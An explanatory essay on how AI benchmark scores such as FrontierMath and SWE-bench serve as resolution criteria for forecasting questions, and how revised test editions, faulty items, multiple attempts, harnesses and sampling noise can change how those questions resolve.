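# Benchmark scores as resolution criteria for AI forecasts, and how they fail

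## What a benchmark-threshold question is made of

Many public forecasts about artificial intelligence depend on a test score. Somebody asks whether an AI system will reach 85% on a certain mathematics test before 2026, a few hundred people estimate the probability, and when the deadline arrives a moderator looks up the best score and resolves the question as yes or no. People still argue about which edition of the test counts, who ran it, how many tries the system had, and whether anyone still updates the page with the scores, even though forecasters like scores because they seem to leave nothing to argue about.

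The answer to a threshold question depends on whether, or when, a benchmark score reaches a stated value. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right, so a model that solves 120 of 300 problems scores 40%. A leaderboard is a page that ranks systems by their scores.

FrontierMath is typical of the harder benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs it with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Grading is still automatic because, as a mathematician who joined the project explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the answer to even the most abstract problem must be a single exact number of about twenty digits or more, which a computer can check at once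 and nobody can guess. When the benchmark came out in late 2024, the best systems scored under 2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A forecasting question is a question about the future together with rules for settling it. Its resolution is the official decision on the outcome, and its resolution source is the page, body or publication that supplies the deciding score. A careful author adds a fallback clause, which specifies what decides the question if that source fails. When the rules give no answer, the platform can annul the question, closing it so that no forecast on it counts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled roughly 8% of its questions.

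The main platforms differ mostly in what forecasters stake. On Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, people enter probabilities, and the site scores their accuracy. Manifold runs markets in play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. The market price is also a forecast. If a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes trades at 34 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of a yes at about 34%.

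### Why forecasters settle on scores

"Will AI do original mathematics by 2026?" is closer to what most people want to know than a question about a benchmark score, but two reasonable judges could answer it differently from the same evidence. A score seems to remove the need for judges, and it is quick to check. Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 questions about the news by hand, and each took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance. Questions are slow to resolve when someone has to establish that something obscure did not happen. With a benchmark, the testing organisation has already paid for the measurement, and if nothing goes wrong, the moderator only has to read one number off a page.

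Numbers also give forecasters something to extrapolate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes the recipe: pick an indicator, estimate how fast it is rising, solve for the date at which it crosses a line. Costa then shows why the objectivity is thinner than it looks, by writing a score as the output of several things at once. In slightly simplified notation:

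Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the published score and θ is the model's underlying ability at the time of the test. The letter p stands for the prompts and agent software around the model, r for the computing budget during the test, j for the judge or grading procedure, and ε for noise. The function h belongs to one version of one benchmark, so a revised test has a new h. Costa offers this as a way to keep track of these factors and doesn't fit it to data. It is still useful for reading any threshold question, because forecasters mostly reason about θ while the question resolves on Y.

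### Four ways to ask

The simplest form is a yes-or-no question: "will the score reach X by date D?" Another form asks what the best score will be on date D. Barnett (2021) posted a question of this kind on Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, about a collection of competition problems, and it resolved three years later at 0.948. A question can also fix the score and leave the date open, as in a Manifold market about the year before which an AI will reach 85% on FrontierMath. Other questions have no target score and ask which company's model will be first on a leaderboard on a given day, so the outcome depends on the rivals as much as on the winner.

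The question forms that involve a score are closely related. Let M(D) be the best score reported by date D, and T(X) the first date on which a score of X or more is reported. Then M(D) ≥ X exactly when T(X) ≤ D. The probabilities on a set of yes-or-no questions with the same deadline and different thresholds therefore give a forecast of the best score. If the threshold is fixed and the deadlines vary, they give a forecast of the date. Traders put 34% on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* and 58% on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*. If both probabilities held on the same day (they may not have), traders were giving a 24% chance that a score above 85% would first be reported in 2027. All this assumes that the test stays the same and that nobody withdraws a score.

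People have made organised forecasts of benchmark scores since at least 2019, when the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 111 questions on benchmark scores, computing power, publication numbers and economic indicators. The questions ran in parallel on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, and their horizons (the time from writing to resolution) ranged from six months to more than six years. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned further benchmark forecasts from Hypermind. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) answered questions about benchmarks and about human extinction. A Harvard student group wrote a series for Metaculus, *AI Benchmarks*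 (2024), on tests such as GPQA and GAIA. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, then ran a survey for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part and forecast five benchmarks, including FrontierMath. Metaculus carried the same questions as its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*.

### One question taken apart

The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. Its title gives a score and a year but leaves open most of the seven points on which a question like this can fail. Similar questions on Manifold have their own rules, which handle these points in very different ways.

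The first part of a benchmark-threshold question is the version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* puts the original set at 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. "The FrontierMath benchmark" could mean the 300, the 50 or all 350. A corrected edition from June 2026 has 338 problems. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* names the tier and adds that an updated version decides the question if it has "comparable difficulty", so somebody has to judge whether the difficulty is comparable.

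Questions also differ in which systems may compete. "An AI" is very broad. The 2028 question on Manifold allows "any fully-automated computer method", with no limit on computing costs. Under AI Digest's rules, which Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* reproduces, a system may not spend more on computing than it would cost to pay a human for the same work. Both sets of rules deal with contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. On the 2028 question, training on the test is cheating and the result doesn't count, while AI Digest may adjust or discard a contaminated score. The usual protection is a held-out set of test items that the organisers keep from the public and from developers.

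The same model can score very differently under different test conditions. One condition is the harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries and checks the answers. Another is the number of attempts. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a model that gets a problem right one time in five has an 83% chance of credit with eight independent attempts. Majority voting also samples many answers, but submits only the most common one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the best single run scored 29%, while 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model on some run. AI Digest's rules allow tools and forbid pass@k, on the grounds that mathematicians don't get to submit several answers and have a machine pick the right one. But the Metaculus page lists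 "tool use is not allowed" as a factor against a yes.

A developer can report its own model's score, or an outside body can evaluate the model independently. The title of the Metaculus question allows either. The 2028 question on Manifold accepts "credible reports", including blog posts, so a company's own announcement could count.

The place where the moderator reads the score is a related but separate part of the question. The full title of Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* specifies both the official index that the moderator must read and the date for reading it, May 1, 2026. Manifold's best-score market for 2025 named AI Digest as its source, and one trader wondered whether AI Digest was tracking the scores at all. The worry is reasonable, since three of the 100 questions that an expert resolved by hand for Bosse and colleagues should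 have been annulled, and in all three the data source had failed to supply the data.

The exact wording of the threshold can change how a question resolves. The Metaculus title requires "more than 85%", while the Manifold market about the year requires "85% or higher". On 300 problems, 85% is exactly 255 correct answers, so a system with 255 would miss the first threshold and meet the second. A larger difficulty is the score ceiling, the highest score a system can honestly reach, which is below 100% when some test items are faulty. An estimate on the Metaculus page put the error rate at "probably 10%". On that estimate, the ceiling was 90%, and a system needed to solve more than 94% of the sound problems to score above 85%. Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Not every error makes a problem unanswerable, but if the official answer was wrong on more than 15% of the problems,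 no honest system could have met the threshold. Scores that cluster just under the ceiling are a sign of saturation, which means the test no longer separates strong models.

The last part of the question is the deadline. "Before 2026" could refer to the day a developer releases a model, the day someone tests it or the day someone publishes the result. The 2028 question on Manifold uses the date of the report, with a cutoff of midnight Pacific Time. The choice matters because testing lags behind release. AI Digest resolved its 2025 question on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, using Gemini 3 Pro's score. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them.

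For the Metaculus question none of this changed the answer. AI Digest put the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%, and a factor on the Metaculus page mentions a result of 49%. The two figures are eight points apart and both are nowhere near 85. (The line did not hold for long afterwards: by the summer of 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached ninety.)

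### What a threshold does to a forecast

A forecaster usually spreads probability over the whole range of possible scores, and a threshold question records only the total probability at or above one score. The Manifold market on the best Tier 4 score of 2026 shows such a spread at one moment in that year. In the table, the third column gives the total probability at or above the bottom of each range, which is the forecast for a threshold question set at that score. The last column recalculates this total assuming that a change in measurement, such as a more generous harness, raises every score by five points and that probability is spread evenly within each range.

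| Score range | Traders' probability | Chance of reaching the bottom of the range | The same, with scores five points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 1% | – | – |
| 30–40% | 3% | 99% | – |
| 40–50% | 8% | 96% | 97.5% |
| 50–60% | 15% | 88% | 92% |
| 60–70% | 30% | 73% | 80.5% |
| 70–80% | 27% | 43% | 58% |
| 80–90% | 12% | 16% | 29.5% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% | 10% |

These traders answer 16% when the threshold is 80. Someone who was certain that the score would land between 75 and 85, and put 16% on the upper half of that range, would give the same answer. Their expectations for the year are quite different, but we can't distinguish them by their answers to this question.

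The five-point lift barely changes the probability of a yes when the threshold is 40, but adds 15 percentage points when it is 70, around where the traders' probability is most concentrated. Once the best system's score is known, the lift either changes the answer or has no effect. With a threshold of 80, five extra points make no difference if the system scores 55, but turn a no into a yes if it scores 78. That also changes how every forecast is graded. Under the Brier score, a common measure that squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, a forecast of 16% receives a penalty of 0.03 if the answer is no and 0.71 if it is yes.

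Luck alone can produce shifts of this kind. If a system averages 85%, its score can vary from run to run with a standard deviation of up to two points on 300 problems, and up to five points on the 50 problems of the old Tier 4. These figures assume that success on one problem doesn't depend on success on another.

FrontierMath had its own close call in 2025, over a much lower threshold. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* was still open when OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model, using its own harness and access to Python. One trader on Manifold objected that this was more than double what Epoch AI had measured for the model, and called the comparison meaningless. Another replied that the figure was real and that the harness was part of the system. An earlier market on the best score had already resolved above 30% based on OpenAI's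 announcement. Late in the year, the best single run in Epoch AI's records was still 29%. The 40.7% score at the end of December put the result beyond dispute, but if the deadline had been a few months earlier, the answer would have depended on whether the moderator used OpenAI's number or Epoch AI's.

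## Revised tests, curated subsets and successor versions

People keep revising a benchmark after forecasters have started to predict its scores. They find wrong answers in it, remove bad problems, select the best ones, or build a new set. A moderator then has to decide whether a score on the changed test still answers the forecasting question.

The smallest change keeps the problem but corrects a mistake in the official solution or the grading program, so a response that used to fail now passes. Removing items changes the denominator, so 240 correct answers are 80% of 300 problems but 81.4% of 295. A curated subset keeps only the items somebody judged sound, or just enough items for an inexpensive run, and it can be much easier than the whole set. A successor is a new test with new items, even when it keeps most of the old name, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

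### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from a report filed on the code-sharing site GitHub about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. A program then runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works. The model never sees the tests, and its change must pass all of them.

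Programmers wrote these tests to check their own repairs, so the tests can reject other repairs that are just as good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that some tests rejected correct fixes and that some reports could reasonably be read in several ways. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It released them that August as SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers began quoting the Verified score when they launched a model.

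By then forecasters had already bet on the older set. Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* covered 2024, and a commenter on its page asked traders whether to switch to Verified. The full set would stay unless a majority favored the switch. The market resolved No. A parallel Metaculus question, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), resolved at 29.38%. "Unassisted" means that the model has to find the right files itself. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?* covered the category in which the model is given them. Epoch AI puts the best score on Verified around the end of 2024 at 55%, or 71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Both scores are above 50%, so switching to Verified would have changed the Manifold market's resolution to Yes with the same models.

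Metaculus did switch to Verified on a different question, *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), whose title is now followed by "[Edit: Verified version]". The question opened on August 16, 2024, the month Verified came out, and resolved as June 12, 2025. An edit that early does little harm, though anyone who had already forecast the full set needed to make a new forecast.

Some questions don't specify which edition of a benchmark counts. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* asks about "the SWE-bench benchmark" and resolves according to OpenAI's first published results. OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores from 2024 on, so the resolution source uses a different edition from the one named in the title.

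### The score ceiling of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%).

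In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original repair that the description never mentions. One problem involves writing a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called "get_annotation". A model that writes the same function under another name fails immediately. Another 26 problems had tests that were too wide. In one of these, programmers had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function together, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one. The last seven had assorted flaws.

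The 59.4% has since taken on a life of its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gives it as a share of the whole benchmark. That can't be right, because 297 of the 500 problems would then be faulty and honest scores would stop at about 41%, half of what models had already reached. The correct share of the whole is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. If no system can solve any of the 82, the score ceiling is

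(500 − 82) / 500 = 418 / 500 = 83.6%.

The best score at the end of 2025 was less than three points below that.

Models can still score higher, because many of these problems are not strictly unsolvable. OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible". A model may guess the function name that the tests require, or it may remember the original fix from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had thought almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, the practical ceiling rises to 449 out of 500, or 89.8%. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the problems have been solved at least once, which is more than the sound problems alone could account for.

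The ceiling could also be lower than 83.6%, since nobody audited the other 362 problems as thoroughly. That seems less of a worry because o3 solved those problems consistently, so their tests can't be rejecting every correct solution, though they may accept wrong ones. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed. Unlike human programmers, the agents in that study had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

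Forecasters had mostly assumed that 100% was attainable. The comment on the Manifold market about 2024 said that it was for Verified. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) drew ten forecasters in February 2025, and their median for the end of the year was 94.2%. The larger AI Digest survey had a median of 88%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained why the forecasts were too high, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's count is well above that range, which makes that explanation more plausible. Some of those forecasters may have judged the models correctly but underestimated how many of the test's problems were faulty.

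Questions with thresholds above the ceiling are rather odd, because a model can reach those thresholds only by solving faulty problems. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) requires 450 solved problems, including at least 32 of the 82 faulty ones. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* requires 475, including at least 57 faulty ones. In May 2026 its traders gave an 82% chance that the year would be 2026, and they may well be right. But the last ten points of such a score would come from problems where a model has to guess or recall what a hidden test demands, whereas the market's background text describes Verified as a set without "ambiguous or unsolvable issues".

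Third parties also remove problems from the test. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems when it runs SWE-bench Verified. This can change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less, since models had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once. A difference of a few tenths of a point will rarely matter unless a question's threshold is very close to the best score.

### SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement

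In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Despite its name, Pro is a successor with different problems from different code projects, some of them private, so a Pro score can't resolve a question about Verified under any ordinary reading. Pro also has more than one edition, with a public set of 731 tasks besides the private ones. A Manifold market on the top score by January 1, 2026 specified "public dataset" in its title.

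In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro's public set. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken (27.4%), while a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro as the replacement, about five months after making it.

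Some of these faults can raise scores, because the tests check too little and an incomplete repair passes. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark mainly in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Excluding these tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark has faults that can block a correct answer, which suggests a ceiling of 75% to 77%. Yet the best pass rate on Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models were already passing tasks that reviewers considered broken.

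### FrontierMath's second edition

Epoch AI has made both small corrections to FrontierMath and one very large one. According to the first edition's changelog, it fixed two Tier 4 problems on January 23, 2026. One had a faulty grading program, and when Epoch AI regraded old answers, those from GPT-5 Pro and several settings of GPT-5.2 proved correct. The other had an error in its problem statement, which Epoch AI corrected before rerunning the problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Each problem is worth about two percentage points on a private set of 48, so GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved both, could gain about four. A question about the best Tier 4 score of 2025 could therefore resolve differently depending on whether the moderator checked the scores before or after the corrections.

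The large revision began on May 11, 2026, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set, and the second edition appeared on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, they corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. The changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

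From these counts one can work out how far an unchanged model's score might move. Suppose it had solved s of N problems, all of them sound. If the maintainers repair c of the others and remove r, the new score lies between

s / (N − r) and (s + c) / (N − r),

depending on how many of the repaired problems the model can solve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38% on the old Tier 4, which is 18 of the 48 private problems. On the new edition, the same answers and the same ability could produce anything from 44% to 73%. For Tiers 1–3, where the model scored 50%, the range runs from 51% to 94%. (A few of the changes may have fallen on public problems, which would narrow both ranges slightly.)

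The table gives the ceilings for all four sets, on the strict assumption that no faulty problem can be solved.

| Test | Problems | Faulty | Strict ceiling | High score on that edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 | 83.6% | 80.9% (end of 2025) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 200–249 | 65.9–72.6% | 80.3% (by July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, first edition | 300 | 128 | 57.3% | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
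| FrontierMath Tier 4, first edition | 50 | 19 | 62% | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

Scores have exceeded the strict ceiling on SWE-bench Pro but not on FrontierMath, and the answer format is a likely reason. A model can guess the function name that a hidden test requires, but it is very unlikely to give a particular wrong twenty-digit number unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. One of the public FrontierMath problems had a misprint, and the grader marked several models wrong for correctly answering the problem as printed. The website Tech Jacks Solutions lists 52% and 40% for the later GPT-5.5 Pro, though it warns that it couldn't confirm who ran the tests. If those figures hold, scores on Tiers 1–3 were rising slowly just below the ceiling, and any extrapolation from them in the spring of 2026 partly reflected the benchmark's errors.

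Two live questions on Manifold treat revised tests in opposite ways. For one, about a score above 80%, Manifold will consider "only the original FrontierMath benchmark", even if Epoch AI adds tiers or problems, and a later note limits the question to Tiers 1–3. A system would need 240 of the 300 original problems. Only 172 were sound, so it would have to get credit for 68 of the 128 faulty ones. Even if only a third of the problems had errors that made them unanswerable, the highest possible score would be 67%. If the first edition is used, the question is almost certain to resolve No, however good systems become at mathematics. But the second edition adds no tiers or problems, so a trader could argue that it is the original benchmark with its mistakes corrected. The rules leave that decision to the question's creator.

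The other question, about the best Tier 4 score of 2026, resolves on the maintainers' updated version if that version has the "comparable difficulty" that Manifold requires. Every problem in the new Tier 4 was already in the old one, so in that sense the difficulty is the same, but measured by scores the new version is easier. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on an agency's blog, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. It puts the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 88% on the new Tier 4 two days after the release. In May, traders had given a 16% chance to a best score of 80% or more. Part of the gap reflects better models, but the correction alone could have moved a forecast by two or three of the market's ten-point ranges.

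FrontierMath already had more than one edition. OpenAI's early results for o3 and o3-mini may have come from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested on 290.

### OSWorld and Humanity's Last Exam

OSWorld, a set of 361 simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, is hard to freeze because its maintainers edit it continuously. Epoch AI quotes its researcher Greg Burnham as saying that an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and that the maintainers have since altered 10% of the instructions. The test also uses live web data in 10% of its tasks, so even in a saved copy, the difficulty of about 36 tasks would depend on what a website shows that day. Later releases are called OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0, so a question that just says "OSWorld" could now refer to at least three versions.

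In AI Digest's survey for 2025, participants forecast the best OSWorld score by the end of the year. The best score at the start was 24.5%, and their median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3% in its review and later changed it to 72.6%. The starting score was measured on the tasks as they were before July, while the models of late 2025 were tested on the edited tasks, so in effect the question was resolved on the maintainers' current version. It is hard to say how much of the 48-point rise came from the models rather than from the edits. The forecast looks decent against either outcome, but participants could not have known which version of the tasks they were forecasting.

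Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions from over a hundred subjects. Its difficulty comes from a filter that also lets mistakes through. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and only questions that the models got wrong went forward. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions. A question with a wrong official answer will nearly always survive this filter, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If one attempt in twenty had a wrong official answer, and all 3,500 of those survived, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. The 5% is only an illustration, and some attempts were probably repeats. After the filter, two rounds of expert review had to catch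 the mistakes. After the release, the organisers also asked the public to report questions that looked wrong.

Metaculus asked for the best score on "the full Humanity's Last Exam" before 2026, and one copy of the page shows a community forecast of 59.4%. The word "full" means that the deciding score has to cover the whole public set, including the roughly 14% of questions that need an image. This rules out text-only scores, such as the 8.5% that the organisers report for DeepSeek R1, and scores on the cleaned-up subsets that others have drawn from the exam. The title doesn't cover the case where the organisers correct an answer halfway through the year, but a model that gained a point that way would presumably keep it.

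### Freezing the test or following its maintainers

Freezing a question to one edition of a benchmark protects people who have already made forecasts. Traders who priced a 50% score on the full SWE-bench in 2024 were betting on a test where the best systems reached about 29%, and a mid-year switch to Verified would have paid those who had been too optimistic. But the frozen edition may later turn out to be full of errors, or people may stop running it. The FrontierMath question with the 80% threshold uses the first edition, which is full of errors and may soon fall out of use, since Epoch AI now labels it "old".

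Following the maintainers keeps a question tied to a test that people still use and trust. This is clearly the better policy when they fix a wrong answer or a broken grader, because forecasters weren't trying to predict how often models would reproduce the test's errors. It works badly when the maintainers' advice keeps changing. A question about SWE-bench Verified that followed OpenAI's recommendation in February 2026 would have moved to SWE-bench Pro, which has different problems. By July OpenAI was advising against that test too, and following its advice again would have meant a second change of test within half a year.

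The size of a correction matters more than what the maintainers call it. Re-marking two problems in a set of 48 can move a score by about four points, which a forecasting question can tolerate. Changing 42% of the problems could move it by more than most forecasters' whole range of uncertainty. A question writer could set a limit in the rules, so that the question follows corrections and removals if they affect no more than, say, 5% of the items, and otherwise uses the old edition for as long as somebody publishes scores on it. Even 5% may be too much when the question's threshold is close to the current record. On SWE-bench Verified, 5% is 25 problems, and the best score rose by only about 30 problems in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the test.

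## Attempts, voting and tools: the conditions behind a score

One model can have several scores on the same edition of a test. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists six scores that GPT-4 had by the summer of 2023 on MATH, the collection of competition problems in Barnett's question: 42.2%, 50.4%, 53.9%, 69.7%, 73.5% and 84.3%. GPT-4 got the lowest score working without code. The highest came from a version of the model that ran Python, used more Python to check its answers, and took a weighted vote over 16 attempts at each problem. In Costa's formula, θ was much the same for both scores, and most of the 42-point difference came from p (the software around the model) and r (the computing budget).

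### Several attempts at one task

The simplest score is single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1. The model answers each task once, and the score is the share it gets right. Pass@k is more generous because it counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

Testers could measure pass@k by making exactly k attempts, but the result would jump around from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew n = 200 samples per task from Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. They counted the number c of correct samples for each task and averaged this expression over all the tasks:

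pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many repetitions. Putting the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. With five samples of a task that the model solves 20% of the time, this simpler estimate averages 52%, while the true pass@5 is 67%. Two testers using different estimators could therefore publish quite different pass@5 scores for the same model.

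On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Codex scored 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A further-trained version, Codex-S, went from 37.7% to 77.5%. The hundred-sample scores (pass@100) assume that someone can use the hidden tests to find a program that works. When Chen and colleagues instead submitted the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, Codex-S scored 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points over a single sample, compared with about 40 when using the hidden tests.

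The best settings also depend on k. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes each answer worse on average, but it also makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of the hundred has to be correct. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different settings.

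### Voting, selection and effort

Majority voting needs no access to the hidden tests, because the system submits its own most common answer. If a model answers a task correctly 60% of the time, the correct answer has a majority among five attempts 68% of the time. But voting can hurt on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, and how much it hurts depends on whether the wrong answers match. The table gives the chance of credit for two kinds of task and the score on a test with equal numbers of each, counting ties as failures.

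| | One attempt | At least one of five | Vote of five, wrong answers all the same | Vote of five, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 20% | 67% | 6% | 26% |
| Easier task | 60% | 99% | 68% | 91% |
| Whole test | 40% | 83% | 37% | 59% |

A true-or-false test is like the fourth column, since there is only one way to be wrong. Competition mathematics is closer to the last column because wrong calculations tend to give many different answers, and voting raises scores there by a lot. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that a mid-sized version of Google's Minerva scored 26.5% on MATH with one attempt and 42.0% by majority vote. The benefit of voting levelled off quickly as the number of samples grew, while pass@k kept rising slowly. This makes sense because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most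 often, whereas each extra attempt under pass@k is another chance to get the right answer by luck.

In best-of-n selection, the system generates n answers, a second model grades them, and the system submits the one with the highest grade. This can beat voting when the system rarely generates the correct answer but the grader can recognise it. A best-of-n score therefore depends on the grader as well as the model that generates the answers.

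Some newer models, called reasoning models, write out a long line of thought before they answer. They can try an approach, correct a mistake and start again within what the tester counts as one attempt. A setting called reasoning effort controls how long they can go on, so banning multiple attempts doesn't hold the computing budget constant.

A score also depends on whether the model may use a calculator, run code or search the web. The harness, the software that manages the model's memory and tools, can matter just as much. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

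### How much of a score is luck

Fixing all these conditions still leaves some noise. For a test on which each task is either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n tasks as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. On 43 tasks, the size of the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, a single problem is worth 2.3 points. The standard error at 80% is 6.1 points, and the interval stretches from 68% to 92%.

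These intervals are a little too wide for a forecasting question that names a fixed test. Miller treats the tasks on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, so the standard error covers both the choice of tasks and the randomness in the model's answers. When the test is fixed, only the randomness in the answers can change the outcome. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chances of answering each task correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance.

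A tester can reduce this part of the variance by running every task several times and averaging the results. In the same example, four runs cut the total variance in half and six cut it by five ninths. Unlike pass@k, averaging doesn't raise the expected score, so a question that forbids "multiple attempts" should explicitly allow it.

Questions about the best score by a certain date also select for lucky runs. Suppose five equally good systems each take a test once, and each system's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best of the five scores will on average be about 2 points above the systems' true level. With a standard deviation of 6.1 points, it will be about 7 points above. These standard deviations are the largest possible for a system that averages 80% on tests of 500 and 43 tasks respectively, and they apply only if every task is equally hard for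 the system. On a small test with many entrants, the record is likely to overstate the best system's true level somewhat.

When a tester uses only some of a benchmark's tasks, the score also depends on which tasks happen to be picked. The resulting error can be larger than the simple formula suggests if the tasks come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave.

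### The MATH dispute of 2023

Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* asked for the highest score as of June 30 in several successive years. It copied the questions that Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned from Hypermind. A model could use scratch space to write out its working, and could train on anything except the test set. The score had to appear in a paper or on a company's official channels, and Steinhardt would decide ambiguous cases. The rules did not limit the number of attempts or mention calculators. When people made their forecasts in July 2022, the record was Minerva's 50.3%, which already relied on majority voting.

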